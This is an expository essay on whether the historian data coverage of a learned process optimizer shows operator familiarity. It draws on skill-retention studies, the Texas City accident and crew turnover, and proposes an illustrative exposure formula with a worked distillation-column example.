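The accident is also evidence against using hands-on hours as a measure of familiarity. Operators had often run the level valve in manual during start-ups, and they deliberately overfilled the column because losing the level could damage the furnace that heated the liquid. The operator at the control board that day believed that the level normally dropped as the column warmed up. The CSB concluded that operators knew the risks of a low level but not those of a high one. They could carry out the routine without recognising the state the column was in. Failed alarms, a poor display and fatigue also contributed, so the operators' actions do not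 reflect only what experience had taught them.

### Practice that a density threshold discards

Operators can get a lot of relevant practice in some periods with little recorded data, because they still largely drive start-ups and grade changes, as Chan and colleagues note. These periods also matter for safety. Wilkins's *In a Crisis, Are Machines Better than Humans?* cites an insurance report that found incidents during start-ups and shutdowns were still a significant factor in refinery losses.

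A density threshold tends to exclude such periods because they are short. If a unit has 19 start-ups in five years, as the Texas City unit did, and each takes 12 hours, they total 228 hours, or about 0.5% of the time. That would fall short of a 500-hour threshold even if the unit spent every hour in the same state, and in practice the hours are spread over many states. A one-class classifier could also exclude all the start-ups, as it could the winter turndown.

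If five crews share these start-ups equally and work by hand for half the time, each crew gets about 23 hours of practice. In the previous section's example, 12,000 hours at the column's normal rate gave each crew four hours of active work on the reflux valve. These invented numbers are not strictly comparable, since a start-up involves many valves, but they show how a density map can rank two regions in the wrong order for operator familiarity. An engineer fitting a steady-state model has good reason to remove start-ups, but the blank area this leaves on the map doesn't show whether crews have worked there.

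### Passing through a state and holding it

Time spent near a state can come from many short visits or one long one. In the imaginary column, operators might go from normal operation to the high rate by first lowering the pressure from 5 to 4 bar and then raising the feed. Each move takes the column through D (100 tonnes an hour and 4 bar), the empty middle of the earlier examples. If 20 moves each spend half an hour near D, the historian holds ten hours of data there, the same as if a crew had held the column at D for a whole shift. The longest unbroken stay would distinguish these cases, but a density threshold uses only the total time.

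Operators have to know when to make the next move if they are passing through D, but staying there requires them to find valve positions that balance the column and to correct it when it drifts.

Some states are easy to pass through and very hard to hold. Take a reactor that can run away, like the one in the HOFLON tests. At some temperature the heat released equals the heat removed, so the reactor could in principle stay there. But suppose that, above this temperature, heat release grows faster than cooling. A small deviation δ from the balance then grows as

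dδ/dt = g·δ, so δ(t) = δ(0)·exp(g·t)

where g depends on how much faster heat release grows. If g is 0.1 per minute and nobody intervenes, a deviation of 1 °C becomes 2.7 °C after ten minutes and 20 °C after half an hour. (The formula holds only for small deviations, so the last figure is rough.) A start-up may cross this temperature in a few minutes without trouble.

If the coverage region includes the crossing, an optimizer may hold the reactor there with constant small corrections. An operator who had to take over would have only minutes to learn how to make them. Coverage rules allow a controller to settle away from past practice, as one of the reactor controllers in Chan and colleagues' study did.

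### Can operators fill in between known states?

A model interpolates between data points, and operators may be able to do something similar. A crew that has run a column at 60 and 140 tonnes an hour probably knows something about running it at 100. Psychologists study a related ability called adaptive transfer, which means applying learned skills in a new situation.

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (2000), tested it with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and participants had to step in when something failed. The team trained 25 students and university staff for about six hours and analysed the 17 who also returned for a later test. At the first test, the share of time that the cabin's conditions were out of range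 depended strongly on the kind of fault:

- 0.4% for faults that participants had practised;
- 2.4% for new faults of the same general type, such as a blocked valve;
- 12.8% for faults of a different kind, in which the usual control panel stopped working and repair was impossible.

In this last group of faults, participants had to find an indirect solution. For example, when the cooler and its panel failed, they could lower the temperature by letting in liquid nitrogen. These faults were harder as well as newer, so novelty alone does not explain the 12.8%. Participants who had learned fixed procedures and those who had learned how the system worked showed no statistically significant difference in keeping the cabin within limits.

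In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (2010), Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues trained 40 engineering and other technical students on the same simulator. One group practised five faults repeatedly. Another practised shifting attention between stabilising the cabin and finding the fault. The third group did the same, and the instructor also froze the simulation to ask what was happening and what to do next. The table gives the percentage of time out of range, first for practised faults and then for new ones.

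| Training | Straight after training | Two weeks later | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 11.6 / 8.8 | 3.5 / 7.4 | 8.6 / 17.5 |
| Shifting attention | 9.5 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 4.3 | 6.4 / 15.5 |
| Shifting attention and questions | 17.6 / 8.4 | 5.1 / 6.2 | 9.8 / 15.7 |

Straight after training, all three groups did better on the new faults than on the practised ones. By six weeks, they did better on the practised ones. The faults changed from test to test, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this. Drill did help people diagnose the faults they had practised. Straight after training, the drill group misdiagnosed 21.5% of the practised faults and 46.2% of the new ones.

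The widest spread between people is in Frank and Kluge's *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer* (2017). They taught 40 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant and kept the 33 who had reached a set output. Two weeks later, after repeating the start-up, the students had to run the plant under conditions they had never practised: one inflow was out of action for the first half of the task, and less waste water arrived than usual. Their output of purified gas ranged from 0 to 948 litres, with a mean of 338.

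Students who scored higher on a test of general mental ability tended to produce more. The correlation was 0.385, which when squared suggests that mental ability accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. Memory scores had no significant effect. These students had all met the same standard after similar training, so a record of their practice would not have predicted who could cope with the change.

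All three experiments tested how people with a few hours of training, rather than working operators, handled new faults. None asked them to run a plant at a load between two familiar ones. The closest match is probably the new faults of a familiar type in Sauer and colleagues' experiment, which participants handled fairly well. It is therefore plausible that operators' skill carries over to a gap in the data where the plant behaves the same way across it. This is much less safe to assume where a different constraint takes over or a usual means of control stops working, and a plot of recorded states may not show where that happens.

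Operators can also apply the wrong experience. Frank and Kluge review evidence that surface similarity helps people recall an earlier case, while structural similarity helps them apply it correctly. At Texas City, the falling level on the screen looked like the level in earlier start-ups. That may have made it easier to recall an explanation that did not fit a column filling to the top.

### A training rule for infrequent operation

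US companies that run hazardous liquid pipelines must give control-room staff a chance to review the relevant procedures before they use setups that are "periodically, but infrequently used" (49 CFR 195.446(h)(5), in eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*). The rule calls the person in the control room a "controller" and the company an "operator", which can confuse readers from other industries. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Remaining Items of Concern*, a presentation from the federal pipeline regulator, lists the same requirement for gas pipelines.

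Under the rule, experienced staff may still need preparation for a setup the pipeline has run before, and rare setups are not forbidden. Plant engineers could likewise use the sparse parts of a coverage region to list states for which crews may need preparation. But the rule doesn't define "infrequently", and its paragraph on rare setups requires only that staff have a chance to read procedures, not that they practise. A separate paragraph requires simulator or tabletop training in recognising abnormal conditions.

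How much a review helps also depends on the procedure. Operators and supervisors did not thoroughly review the start-up procedure before the Texas City start-up, although BP's guidelines called for it. The CSB found that the procedure was out of date and had no instructions for stopping a start-up partway and having another crew resume it, as happened that morning. The refinery also had no simulator for practising start-ups.

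## Departed crews and fading skill

Even if crews learned a lot during the recorded hours, the current operators may no longer have that experience. Several crews shared the hours, some of the people have since left, and those who stayed have forgotten part of what they knew. Historian data does not show any of this, and a density threshold counts an hour from nine years ago the same as an hour from last week, regardless of who was operating the plant.

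### Hours shared among crews

A plant that runs day and night needs several crews. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014) gives five to six for each nuclear power unit. Split among five crews, the imaginary column's 12,000 hours at its normal rate come to 2,400 hours per crew, which is still a lot of operation.

Rare events do not divide so neatly. If a pump trips and the upset lasts an hour, one crew handles it and the others hear about it later. If every trip is equally likely to fall to any of the five crews, the chance that a given crew has handled none after n trips is

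(4/5)ⁿ

If each trip is equally likely to fall to any of five crews, the chance that a given crew has never dealt with one is 33% after five trips and 11% after ten. So even when a plant's historian holds five well-recorded trips, on average between one and two of the five crews have never dealt with a trip.

Experience of longer events can be spread just as unevenly among crews. If the 300 hours of winter turndown came in ten 30-hour cold spells, each spell would span three or four twelve-hour shifts, and the same two crews, alternating days and nights, could cover them all. Individual crews' hours would then differ widely from the average of 60.

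Members of one crew also learn different things from the same event. Kluge explains that the console operator controls the process through the DCS, while field operators check equipment and sensors in the plant. A field operator who spent an upset closing a valve by hand may have learned little about how the upset looked on the screens.

### People who have left

If a share a of the operators leaves each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, the share still present after t years is

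(1 − a)ᵗ

Suppose the column's old high-rate campaign, cluster C, ended six years ago. If 5% of the operators have left each year since, 74% of those who ran it are still there. If 10% have left each year, 53% are still there.

The campaign lasted 4,000 hours, or 800 for each of five crews. If two people in each crew took turns at the console, each spent 400 hours there. With turnover of 10% a year, about five of today's ten console operators would have 400 hours each and the other five would have none. The average is about 210 hours, but no operator would have close to that amount.

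Departures are rarely random. Retirement removes the longest-serving people, who are often the only ones who worked through the oldest campaigns. A plant that hired a large group when it opened may lose hardly anyone for 25 years and then most of that group within five. An industry-wide turnover rate is therefore a poor substitute for the plant's own staff list, with the dates each person joined and left the console. Promotions and transfers count as departures too, since a former operator who now works days in another building cannot take over a column during a night shift.

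Honeywell and HOFLON's developers both offer their software partly to address the retirement of experienced operators. If they are right about the problem, the plants with the most reason to buy a learned optimizer are also the ones where the coverage region is the weakest evidence of operator familiarity.

### Two weeks without a start-up

Operators who stay also forget, and some skills fade within weeks. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018), Frank and Kluge measured this forgetting on the simulated waste-water plant they had used to study how people adapt to new conditions. They ran three experiments, each with 80 engineering students who had never seen the plant.

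The students trained for about two hours, practising the start-up with a manual and then performing it four times without one. In the first experiment the start-up was a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, the steps after the thirteenth depended on a temperature. In the third, students also had to carry out a short second sequence when the level in one tank passed a limit. Frank and Kluge excluded 14 students who did not reach a minimum output.

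One group in each experiment then had no contact with the plant until a retest two weeks after training. The other three groups had a half-hour refresher after the first week:

- *written exercises*, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant;
- *a test*, which was a single start-up from memory;
- *practice*, which was four start-ups with the manual.

The table shows the average output of purified gas in litres. The first column of figures is for the group without a refresher, tested straight after training. The other columns are from the retest.

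| Start-up | After training | Retest, no refresher | Retest, written exercises | Retest, test | Retest, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 337 | 83 | 113 | 135 | 207 |
| Branching sequence | 396 | 19 | 1 | 160 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 157 | 159 | 294 |

Without a refresher, output fell by 75% to 95%. These figures exaggerate the forgetting, because they compare each student's best of four attempts after training with the first attempt at the retest. An early mistake could also reduce output to nothing, because students had only three or four minutes and the plant produced gas only if they got through the last steps. Measured by mistakes, performance declined less. The groups without a refresher made 11% to 27% of the possible mistakes after training and 53% to 67% at the retest.

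The comparison between groups is sounder, because Frank and Kluge measured every group the same way. Across the three experiments, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who did not, and practice helped more than the other two methods. On the branching sequence, though, the three refresher groups together did not produce reliably more gas than the group without a refresher, and the written exercises did not help at all.

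In two earlier experiments with 68 participants each, Frank and Kluge found that practising a start-up procedure, or demonstrating it as a test, preserved students' ability to perform it. Students who rehearsed it on paper or took a knowledge test still knew the procedure later, but had become moderately worse at carrying it out.

Stress can add to the problem. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) retested 76 students after a two-week gap. Half of them first had to give a mock job interview and do mental arithmetic in front of a cold, silent panel. The stressed students produced as much gas as the others but were worse at a second task, checking and reporting a tank level every 50 seconds. An operator in a real upset, with managers watching, might likewise carry out the steps but lose track of a level.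 In the same study, students without a refresher did significantly worse overall.

All these participants were students with a few hours' training, as were those on the Lamar debutanizer, whose accuracy halved in two weeks. Frank and Kluge expect job experience to slow the loss of skill somewhat but not prevent it. They limit their findings to weeks of disuse, but a coverage region may contain states that nobody has run for years.

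### Forgetting over months and years

For longer gaps, the best evidence comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 457 reports. On average, without using a skill, people had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy, about 13 months on tests of speed, and 11 months on tests that combined the two.

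Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, which comes to 0.52 over 6.5 months. If scores follow a normal distribution, someone who was average when newly trained would drop to about the 30th percentile of the newly trained group. Speed fell more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month. An operator returning to a task after a long gap may therefore keep more speed than accuracy, which is a problem during an upset.

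Tatel's (2023) dissertation on nearly the same set of reports, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, estimated that the whole gain from training disappears within one to two and a half years. At that rate, operators who had not worked on the high-rate campaign for six years would retain little of what they learned there.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for people who have kept running the same column at other rates. The estimates are for skills that people did not use, and much of what an operator needs at a high rate is also useful at a normal one. There are also large differences between tasks that the averages do not show. Tatel defines a procedural skill as a learned action with a physical output, so the analysis leaves out recognition tests and spoken answers. It provides little evidence about whether an operator can still look at a set of trends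 and name the fault.

### Which skills fade first

Older research mostly found that people forget procedures sooner than they lose manual control skills. Sitterley and Berge (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, tested people on a simulated space launch after gaps of one to six months. Their manual control had declined only moderately by three months, but their performance on procedures was much worse after one month and dropped sharply again at four. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, describes a similar result from 1960 for instrument flying. After 120 days, people had lost more of the procedures than of their ability to keep the aircraft on track, and emergency procedures were among the worst affected.

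Airline pilots show something similar after years of automation. In a 2014 experiment, 16 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

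The pilots' manual flying held up fairly well. On the approach to landing, without either aid, they missed three of 48 assigned speeds and none of the assigned altitudes, although they had more trouble with speed after breaking off a landing. Keeping track of the route was harder. Seven of the 16 pilots misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

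The researchers also switched off the system that normally alerts pilots to instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. The operators at Texas City also had an instrument with a believable but wrong reading, and the remedy there was also to compare it with other measurements.

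Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so some errors may have come from tasks that were harder or that the pilots had never learned well. Pilots who said they sometimes practised recognising failures did no better than the rest. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This suggests people who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills better, but a correlation among 16 pilots cannot establish it.

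Evidence is mixed on whether diagnostic skill fades faster than skill at operating valves. A 1998 meta-analysis of 53 articles found greater losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. But *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022), a review of 58 documents, lists fixed sequences, such as starting up a power plant, among the tasks most prone to decay. Continuous tasks, including problem-solving and making judgements, are among those retained better, perhaps because they require deeper thought or because people practise them more often at work.

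These findings may be compatible, because diagnosis involves more than one skill. Operators use their general understanding of the plant every day, for example to work out why more steam raises the temperature, so it probably lasts. They may need a specific check, such as comparing the flows in and out of a column when its level looks odd, only once in several years, so their memory of it probably fades much sooner.

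Moving a valve also combines physical and mental skill. The physical part is a mouse click, which nobody forgets. The hard part is knowing which valve to move, how far, in what order and how long to wait. The fact that pilots retain their hand-flying skill is therefore only limited reassurance for a control room. The closest equivalent is holding a level steady by hand, which crews may still be able to do after months without practice. An operator who passes a drill in this has not shown that they can restart the column or find the cause of a fault.

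People sometimes retain even long procedures. In a 1978 experiment that Gawron describes, people who learned to run a painting line with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings showed no significant loss after 70 days. Several reviews that Gawron cites identify the level people reach in training as the main predictor of how much they retain, so a crew that has restarted a unit 30 times may forget far less than a student who has done it four times.

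### The model and the crew age on different clocks

Old records become less useful to the model when the plant changes, and less useful as evidence about the crew when people leave or go without practice. These processes are largely independent, so an engineer cannot judge one from the other.

The age of a record is only a rough guide to its value for the model. Fouling shifts the relation between steam flow and temperature a little every week, while replacing the tubes changes it at once. Old data can also become useful again. After a heat exchanger is cleaned, records from just after the previous cleaning may describe it better than last month's records do.

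An operator's skill at each task fades from the last time they practiced it, and more practice can restore it quickly. According to a 1972 review that Gawron quotes, people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials. Refresher sessions can therefore be shorter than the original training, but an operator handling an upset may not get a second trial.

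Data sometimes go out of date sooner than experience does. Suppose contractors replaced the imaginary column's internal trays two months ago. A model of how reflux affects purity may now need data from those two months alone. Each crew has restarted the column by hand about twice a year for ten years, but a two-month cut-off would probably leave only one or two restarts across all five crews. Three or four crews would then look like beginners. They still know the order of the steps and the early signs of trouble, although they will have to relearn some of the valve positions.

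Experience can also disappear while the data remain valid. Klostermann and colleagues describe a chemical plant that Hurricane Harvey flooded in 2017. The operators could not keep a flammable material cold enough, and it decomposed and caught fire, endangering people up to 1.5 miles away. The operators had prepared for the hurricane. The site had flooded severely before, but none of the experienced operators could remember how badly, so they did not recognise the danger. An old record of the water level would still have been as informative as when it was made.

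One cut-off date cannot work for both model validity and operator familiarity. If engineers keep only the two months of data since the trays were replaced, they ignore most of the crews' useful experience. If they keep ten years, they credit today's crews with events that only former colleagues handled, and they may also give the model data from equipment that no longer exists. Engineers need a cut-off based on the maintenance history for the model, and the date when each operator last did the task for the crew.

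### Knowledge that outlasts a crew

A plant manager could object that this assumes operators learn only from their own shifts. Plants also have written procedures, handovers, mentors and simulators, which can pass on experience from people who have left. Some of these can also prepare a crew for a state the plant has never been in.

The strongest part of this reply concerns written procedures. Fixed sequences are among the things people forget fastest, but they are also the easiest to write down. Frank and Kluge's students had no manual at the retest, but an operator restarting a column normally would have one. With an accurate procedure to follow, the loss would probably be much smaller than the table shows.

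Procedures help less when the operator does not know which one applies, or when the plant responds in a way the procedure's writers did not expect. They also have to be current, and the start-up procedure at Texas City was out of date. The experiments give little evidence that reading keeps a crew ready. On the branching start-up, students who had done the written exercises produced almost no gas, while those who had performed one start-up from memory averaged 160 litres.

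This also limits what a handover can do. Four crews can learn from a good log about the pump trip that the fifth crew handled, and they may recognise the next trip sooner, but reading the log gives them no practice in restoring the flow.

Klostermann and colleagues report that people who taught a complex task to others retained more of it themselves. Pairing veterans with newcomers may therefore slow the veterans' own forgetting as well as prepare the plant for their retirement. But the pair can practise together on the plant itself only in operating states that occur while both work there. For a campaign that ended six years ago, the veteran can offer explanations and stories, or run it with the newcomer on a simulator.

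Simulators can give crews hands-on practice in states that are missing from the historian. A coverage region can therefore understate operator familiarity as well as overstate it. A crew that has rehearsed a total loss of cooling several times may know that state better than one that ran the plant through it once, years ago. The same review found that training people to understand how the parts of a system interact helped them after long gaps and in new situations, and that how closely the equipment looked like the real thing mattered less.

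Evidence from the chemical industry is encouraging but limited. *What should I do now?* describes two small field studies of short refreshers. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people used teamwork skills more after practising them in three sessions at work. Both studies measured people before and after training, so part of the improvement may have come from repeating the tests.

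Occasional practice may also preserve less skill than regular operation does. Gawron describes a 1967 comparison of 176 military pilots. Those who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than those who flew as part of their duties, especially in tasks that combined rapid information flow with manual control. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to treat an annual simulator session as equal to a year at the console.

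Refresher training is compulsory in aviation, shipping and nuclear power, but not in every high-risk industry, according to Klostermann and colleagues. *What should I do now?* finds no comparable standard in the chemical industry. The plant's training records are therefore needed to show whether a crew has practised a given state on a simulator.

If a supplier builds the simulator from historian data and the plant trains both the optimizer and the crew on it, both may learn the same wrong response. Operators would then be least likely to notice the optimizer's mistakes in the states where the historian has no data to correct them. An engineer can reduce this risk by basing the crew's simulator on physical equations, or by having experienced operators check how it behaves in those states before anyone trains on it.

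## Estimating operator exposure from plant records

A coverage region doesn't show who was on shift, what they were doing or how long ago the plant operated there. Plants often keep this information in other records, which engineers could combine to estimate operator exposure, meaning how much relevant and recent practice each operator has had in a region. There appears to be no published measure of exposure by operating region, so the calculation in this section is only an illustration, and its weights are guesses that have not been checked against operators' performance.

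### Records beyond the process values

Process values show where the plant was. An exposure estimate needs at least four other kinds of record:

- *controller modes and APC status*, to show whether an operator or a controller was choosing each valve position;
- *the log of operator actions*, often called the audit trail, to show setpoint changes, valve moves and alarm acknowledgements;
- *shift rosters and console log-ins*, to show who was there;
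- *simulator records*, to show practice in states that the plant itself may never have visited.

All of these records have flaws. Siang and colleagues warn that a tag may hold a calculated value even if it looks like a raw signal, so engineers should check the control logic to see what a mode tag means. A roster shows who was due to work, but not who swapped shifts or sat at the console. Log-ins may not identify the operator either, because a crew may share one. US pipeline companies should have better records than most, because eCFR's *Control room management* requires them to have a way of recording shift changes and handovers.

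The action log also leaves out much of an operator's work. In *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*, Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues distinguish primary actions, such as moving a valve or acknowledging an alarm, from secondary ones, such as talking to colleagues, checking a manual and thinking about causes. Control systems record the primary actions but usually cannot record the secondary ones. Recognising a state and predicting how it will develop consist mostly of secondary actions, so the log is better evidence of manual control than of these other two parts of operator familiarity.

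### What researchers have done with operator logs

Most published work on these logs is meant to capture good practice so that software can later suggest it to operators. For example, in *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues at the automation company ABB group manual actions that happened close together into a case. They then compare the sensor values just before the case with long-run averages to find out what prompted it. They tested this on six months of data from a medium-sized power plant that stores 8,000 signals and generates about 80 million events a year.

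The tool measures the number and duration of manual interventions in each area of the plant. An area is a set of equipment, so these figures show where operators intervene but not in which operating states. Since the method also looks up the plant's condition before each intervention, an engineer could probably place the interventions on a coverage map. Adding the names of the people on shift would then give a rough record of exposure.

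Hu and colleagues searched a log of 13,917 events for responses that regularly follow particular alarms. They scored each pair of events A and B like this:

(|A > B| − |B > A|) / (|A > B| + |B > A| + 1)

Here |A > B| is the number of times B came directly after A. The analysis kept only pairs that scored at least 0.9. If a response always follows its alarm and never precedes it, the score after n occurrences is n/(n + 1), so the pair needs nine occurrences to qualify. If a pump has tripped five times, the pair would score only 0.83, even if every crew responded correctly. The method also drops events below a minimum count. These filters make sense for finding routine practice, but an exposure estimate matters most for rare events.

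Other researchers measure how busy operators are. According to Emerson (2021), James Henry of Lamar University planned to vary students' workload on a simulated debutanizer, from boredom to overload, and look for the level at which they respond best. Henry wanted plants to be able to calculate the resulting measures from their own historian data. Such measures could show that an operator made 200 moves in a shift, but not whether the operator had ever made such moves at low feed rate.

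*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing logged behaviour against performance. Its 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and the analysis covered 87 of them. To predict who would fail, two statistical models used log data, such as the number of alarms, response time and screens opened, along with the type of fault and the operator's support tools. Both had an area under the curve of about 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

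That result is weaker as a forecast than it looks. The most informative predictor was the number of alarms, and a failing response itself sets off more alarms, so the models partly detected failures that were already under way. A forecast based on exposure would have to be made before the fault begins. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire answers, their step-by-step selection kept ratings of workload and situation awareness but dropped self-rated familiarity and training. This is only weak evidence against exposure, because people with such similar backgrounds may have differed little in either, and self-ratings don't measure practice directly.

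In nuclear power, *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) includes familiarity with the scenario in a five-level score for training. However, five experts assigned the scores by reading reports of past events and did not count operators' hours of exposure.

Aviation has better evidence that recent practice matters. *Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. This supports giving recent hours more weight than old ones. But the study compared fleets on a single task and does not show how to compare practice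 in different operating states.

### A formula and an imaginary column

The simplest estimate adds up the hours that operator p spent on shift in region R and gives each hour two weights:

E(p, R) = Σ Δtᵢ · m(modeᵢ) · 2^(−ageᵢ / h)

The sum runs over the historian records that fall in R and were logged while p was on shift, and Δtᵢ is the time that record i represents. The mode weight m is 1 for an hour in manual and less than 1 for an hour in automatic. The last factor is the age weight, which halves every h years. If we set both weights to 1 and ignore the roster, we get the hours that a density threshold uses.

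Since every loop has its own mode, it makes sense to calculate E for one loop or task at a time. Take the steam valve on the imaginary distillation column and a half-life of one year. Five crews share the hours equally, with one person at the console in each. The history below is partly new, and puts the high-rate campaign further back than the earlier example did:

- **A**, normal rate: 12,000 hours spread evenly over the last two years, 2% of them in manual.
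- **B**, winter turndown: 300 hours, all in manual, treated as spread evenly over the same two years.
- **C**, the old high-rate campaign: 4,000 hours in manual, twelve years ago.
- **D**, the empty middle: no hours.

For hours spread evenly over two years, the average age weight is

(1 − 2⁻²) / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.54

At A, each operator has 2,400 hours on shift, of which 48 are in manual. If automatic hours are excluded, exposure is 48 × 0.54, or about 26 hours. At C, each operator who was there has 800 hours, but twelve halvings reduce this by a factor of 4,096, to about 0.2 hours.

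| Place | Hours on shift per operator | Hours in manual per operator | Exposure if automatic hours count 0 | Exposure if automatic hours count 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 48 | 26 | 153 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 32 | 32 |
| C | 800 | 800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranked by data density, the places are A, C, B, D. With a weight of 0, exposure is highest at B and almost zero at C. Only operators who have been at the plant for twelve years have the 0.2 hours at C.

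Whether crews have more exposure at A or at B depends on the weight, m, given to automatic hours. Exposure is equal when 48 + 2,352m = 60, which gives m = 0.005. If an hour of watching the controller is worth more than about 18 seconds of hand control, the crews have more exposure at A. Nobody has measured this weight. The experiments on watching and controlling suggest that it is small for taking over by hand, but they cannot distinguish 0.001 from 0.01. The weight could be much larger for recognising a state on the screens, so a plant might need separate estimates for recognition and hand control.

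Simulator practice can be added to the sum as another mode with its own weight. If each operator spent four hours last week practising at D on a good simulator, exposure at D would rise from 0 to as much as 4 hours, although the historian would still have no data there. The formula also leaves out carry-over between regions. If a tenth of the exposure at A and B carried over to D, each operator would have about 6 hours of exposure there.

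### The half-life is a guess too

No control-room data directly support the one-year half-life, but economists have estimated how fast whole organisations forget. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly, and that cumulative output significantly overstates how long it lasts. Benkard studied aircraft production in *Learning and Forgetting* and also found that experience loses value over time, and that only some of it transfers from one generation of an aircraft to the next.

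The rates of forgetting are in dispute. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to archive records of US wartime shipbuilding and found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut, quotes the figures second-hand as 15% to 25% a month for Argote and colleagues and 3% to 6% for Thompson. These rates imply half-lives of about 2 to 4 months and 11 to 23 months, respectively.

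A half-life of one year is within Thompson's range, but a shipyard's rate is unsuitable for an individual operator because organisations lose knowledge both when people leave and when those who stay forget. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* sets out a way to separate the two, using data on ambulance companies. The exposure formula already accounts for departures through the roster, so applying an organisation's rate as well would count them twice.

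The half-life does not affect the order of A and B, because their hours come from the same two years. But increasing the half-life from two years to three raises exposure at C from 12.5 hours to 50, slightly above B's 48.

In the Lamar experiment, accuracy halved in two weeks and then levelled off. No half-life fits this pattern. A two-week half-life would match the initial drop but would also predict a fall to an eighth of the starting level after six weeks. A one-year half-life would predict a loss of less than 3% in the first two weeks.

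A curve that falls to a floor f fits the pattern better:

age weight = f + (1 − f) · 2^(−age / h)

With a floor of 0.5 and the same one-year half-life, exposure at C rises from 0.2 to 400 hours, far more than anywhere else on the column. The 400-hour figure is hard to believe, since the experiment followed students for six weeks, not twelve years. Still, the estimate for old campaigns depends heavily on the shape of the decay curve, which nobody has measured beyond the first few weeks of running under APC.

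### Model validity and operator familiarity together

Even a rough exposure estimate lets engineers ask about the model and the crew separately. There are four possible combinations.

| Model | Crew | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Familiar | Let the optimizer run, and schedule enough hand practice to keep the crew familiar |
| Valid | Unfamiliar | Rehearse a takeover first, and provide a fallback that does not depend on hand control in that state |
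| Invalid | Familiar | Keep the optimizer off or limit it to advice, and let the crew run the plant |
| Invalid | Unfamiliar | Stay out, except for a planned trial with a safe way back |

A valid model with an unfamiliar crew is the easiest combination to miss, because no problem shows while the optimizer is working. The reactor start-ups that Chan and colleagues used were all under automatic control, so they would give operators no exposure to manual control. At a real plant with such a record, the fallback might be a tested automatic sequence that brings the reactor to a safe temperature, or a shutdown. Strobhar told Chemical Processing that some batch plants, which make products in separate lots, already accept that nobody can run them by hand if the automation fails. He thinks that is probably not an option for large continuous plants.

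When the crew is familiar with the operating conditions but the model is not valid, which may happen after contractors replace the column's trays, operators can run step tests by hand to give the model new data. They are also more likely to notice if the optimizer's advice is wrong.

The model has no plant data from D and the crew has no direct experience there, so each is a weaker check on the other's errors. If the predicted profit at D is large enough to justify a trial, engineers could move the plant towards it in steps and check the model after each one, which would also give the operators practice.

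These combinations need two separate cut-offs, and a long historian record does not justify lowering either. The cut-off for the crew should also depend on how quickly a mistake becomes serious. Five hours of practice may be enough for a tank that takes a day to overflow but not for a reactor that can run away in minutes.

### Limit, penalty or warning

Engineers could build exposure into the optimizer as a hard limit, for example by letting it enter a region only if the operator at the console has at least 20 hours of exposure there. This rule is clear and would keep the column away from C and D.

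The permitted region would also change at every shift change, so the optimizer might have to move the plant just as a new crew took over, which is a bad time for a transient. The region would also shrink if the optimizer did all the operating. Without new practice, each operator's 32 hours at B would fall below 20 after about eight months, even if the plant hadn't changed. The optimizer could then no longer run at B, and no one would regain the missing exposure while the plant stayed away from it.

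A penalty is more flexible. The optimizer could maximise

predicted profit − c · max(0, 20 − E)

where c is a price for each missing hour of exposure. At $10 an hour of operation for each missing hour, entering D would carry a penalty of $200 an hour. The optimizer would go there if it predicted a gain of $201. But D is where the predicted gain is least reliable, so the optimizer could trade away the crew's safety margin for a profit that does not exist. A penalty also keeps the decision hidden from the operators, who would see only the new setpoints.

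A warning leaves the decision with people. Before moving to C, the optimizer could display a warning that the crew has had almost no recent practice running the plant by hand there and that the plant last ran there twelve years ago. The operator could then review the procedure, call in someone with more experience or refuse the move. The operator can also say if the estimate is wrong, perhaps because an operator ran a similar column at another site.

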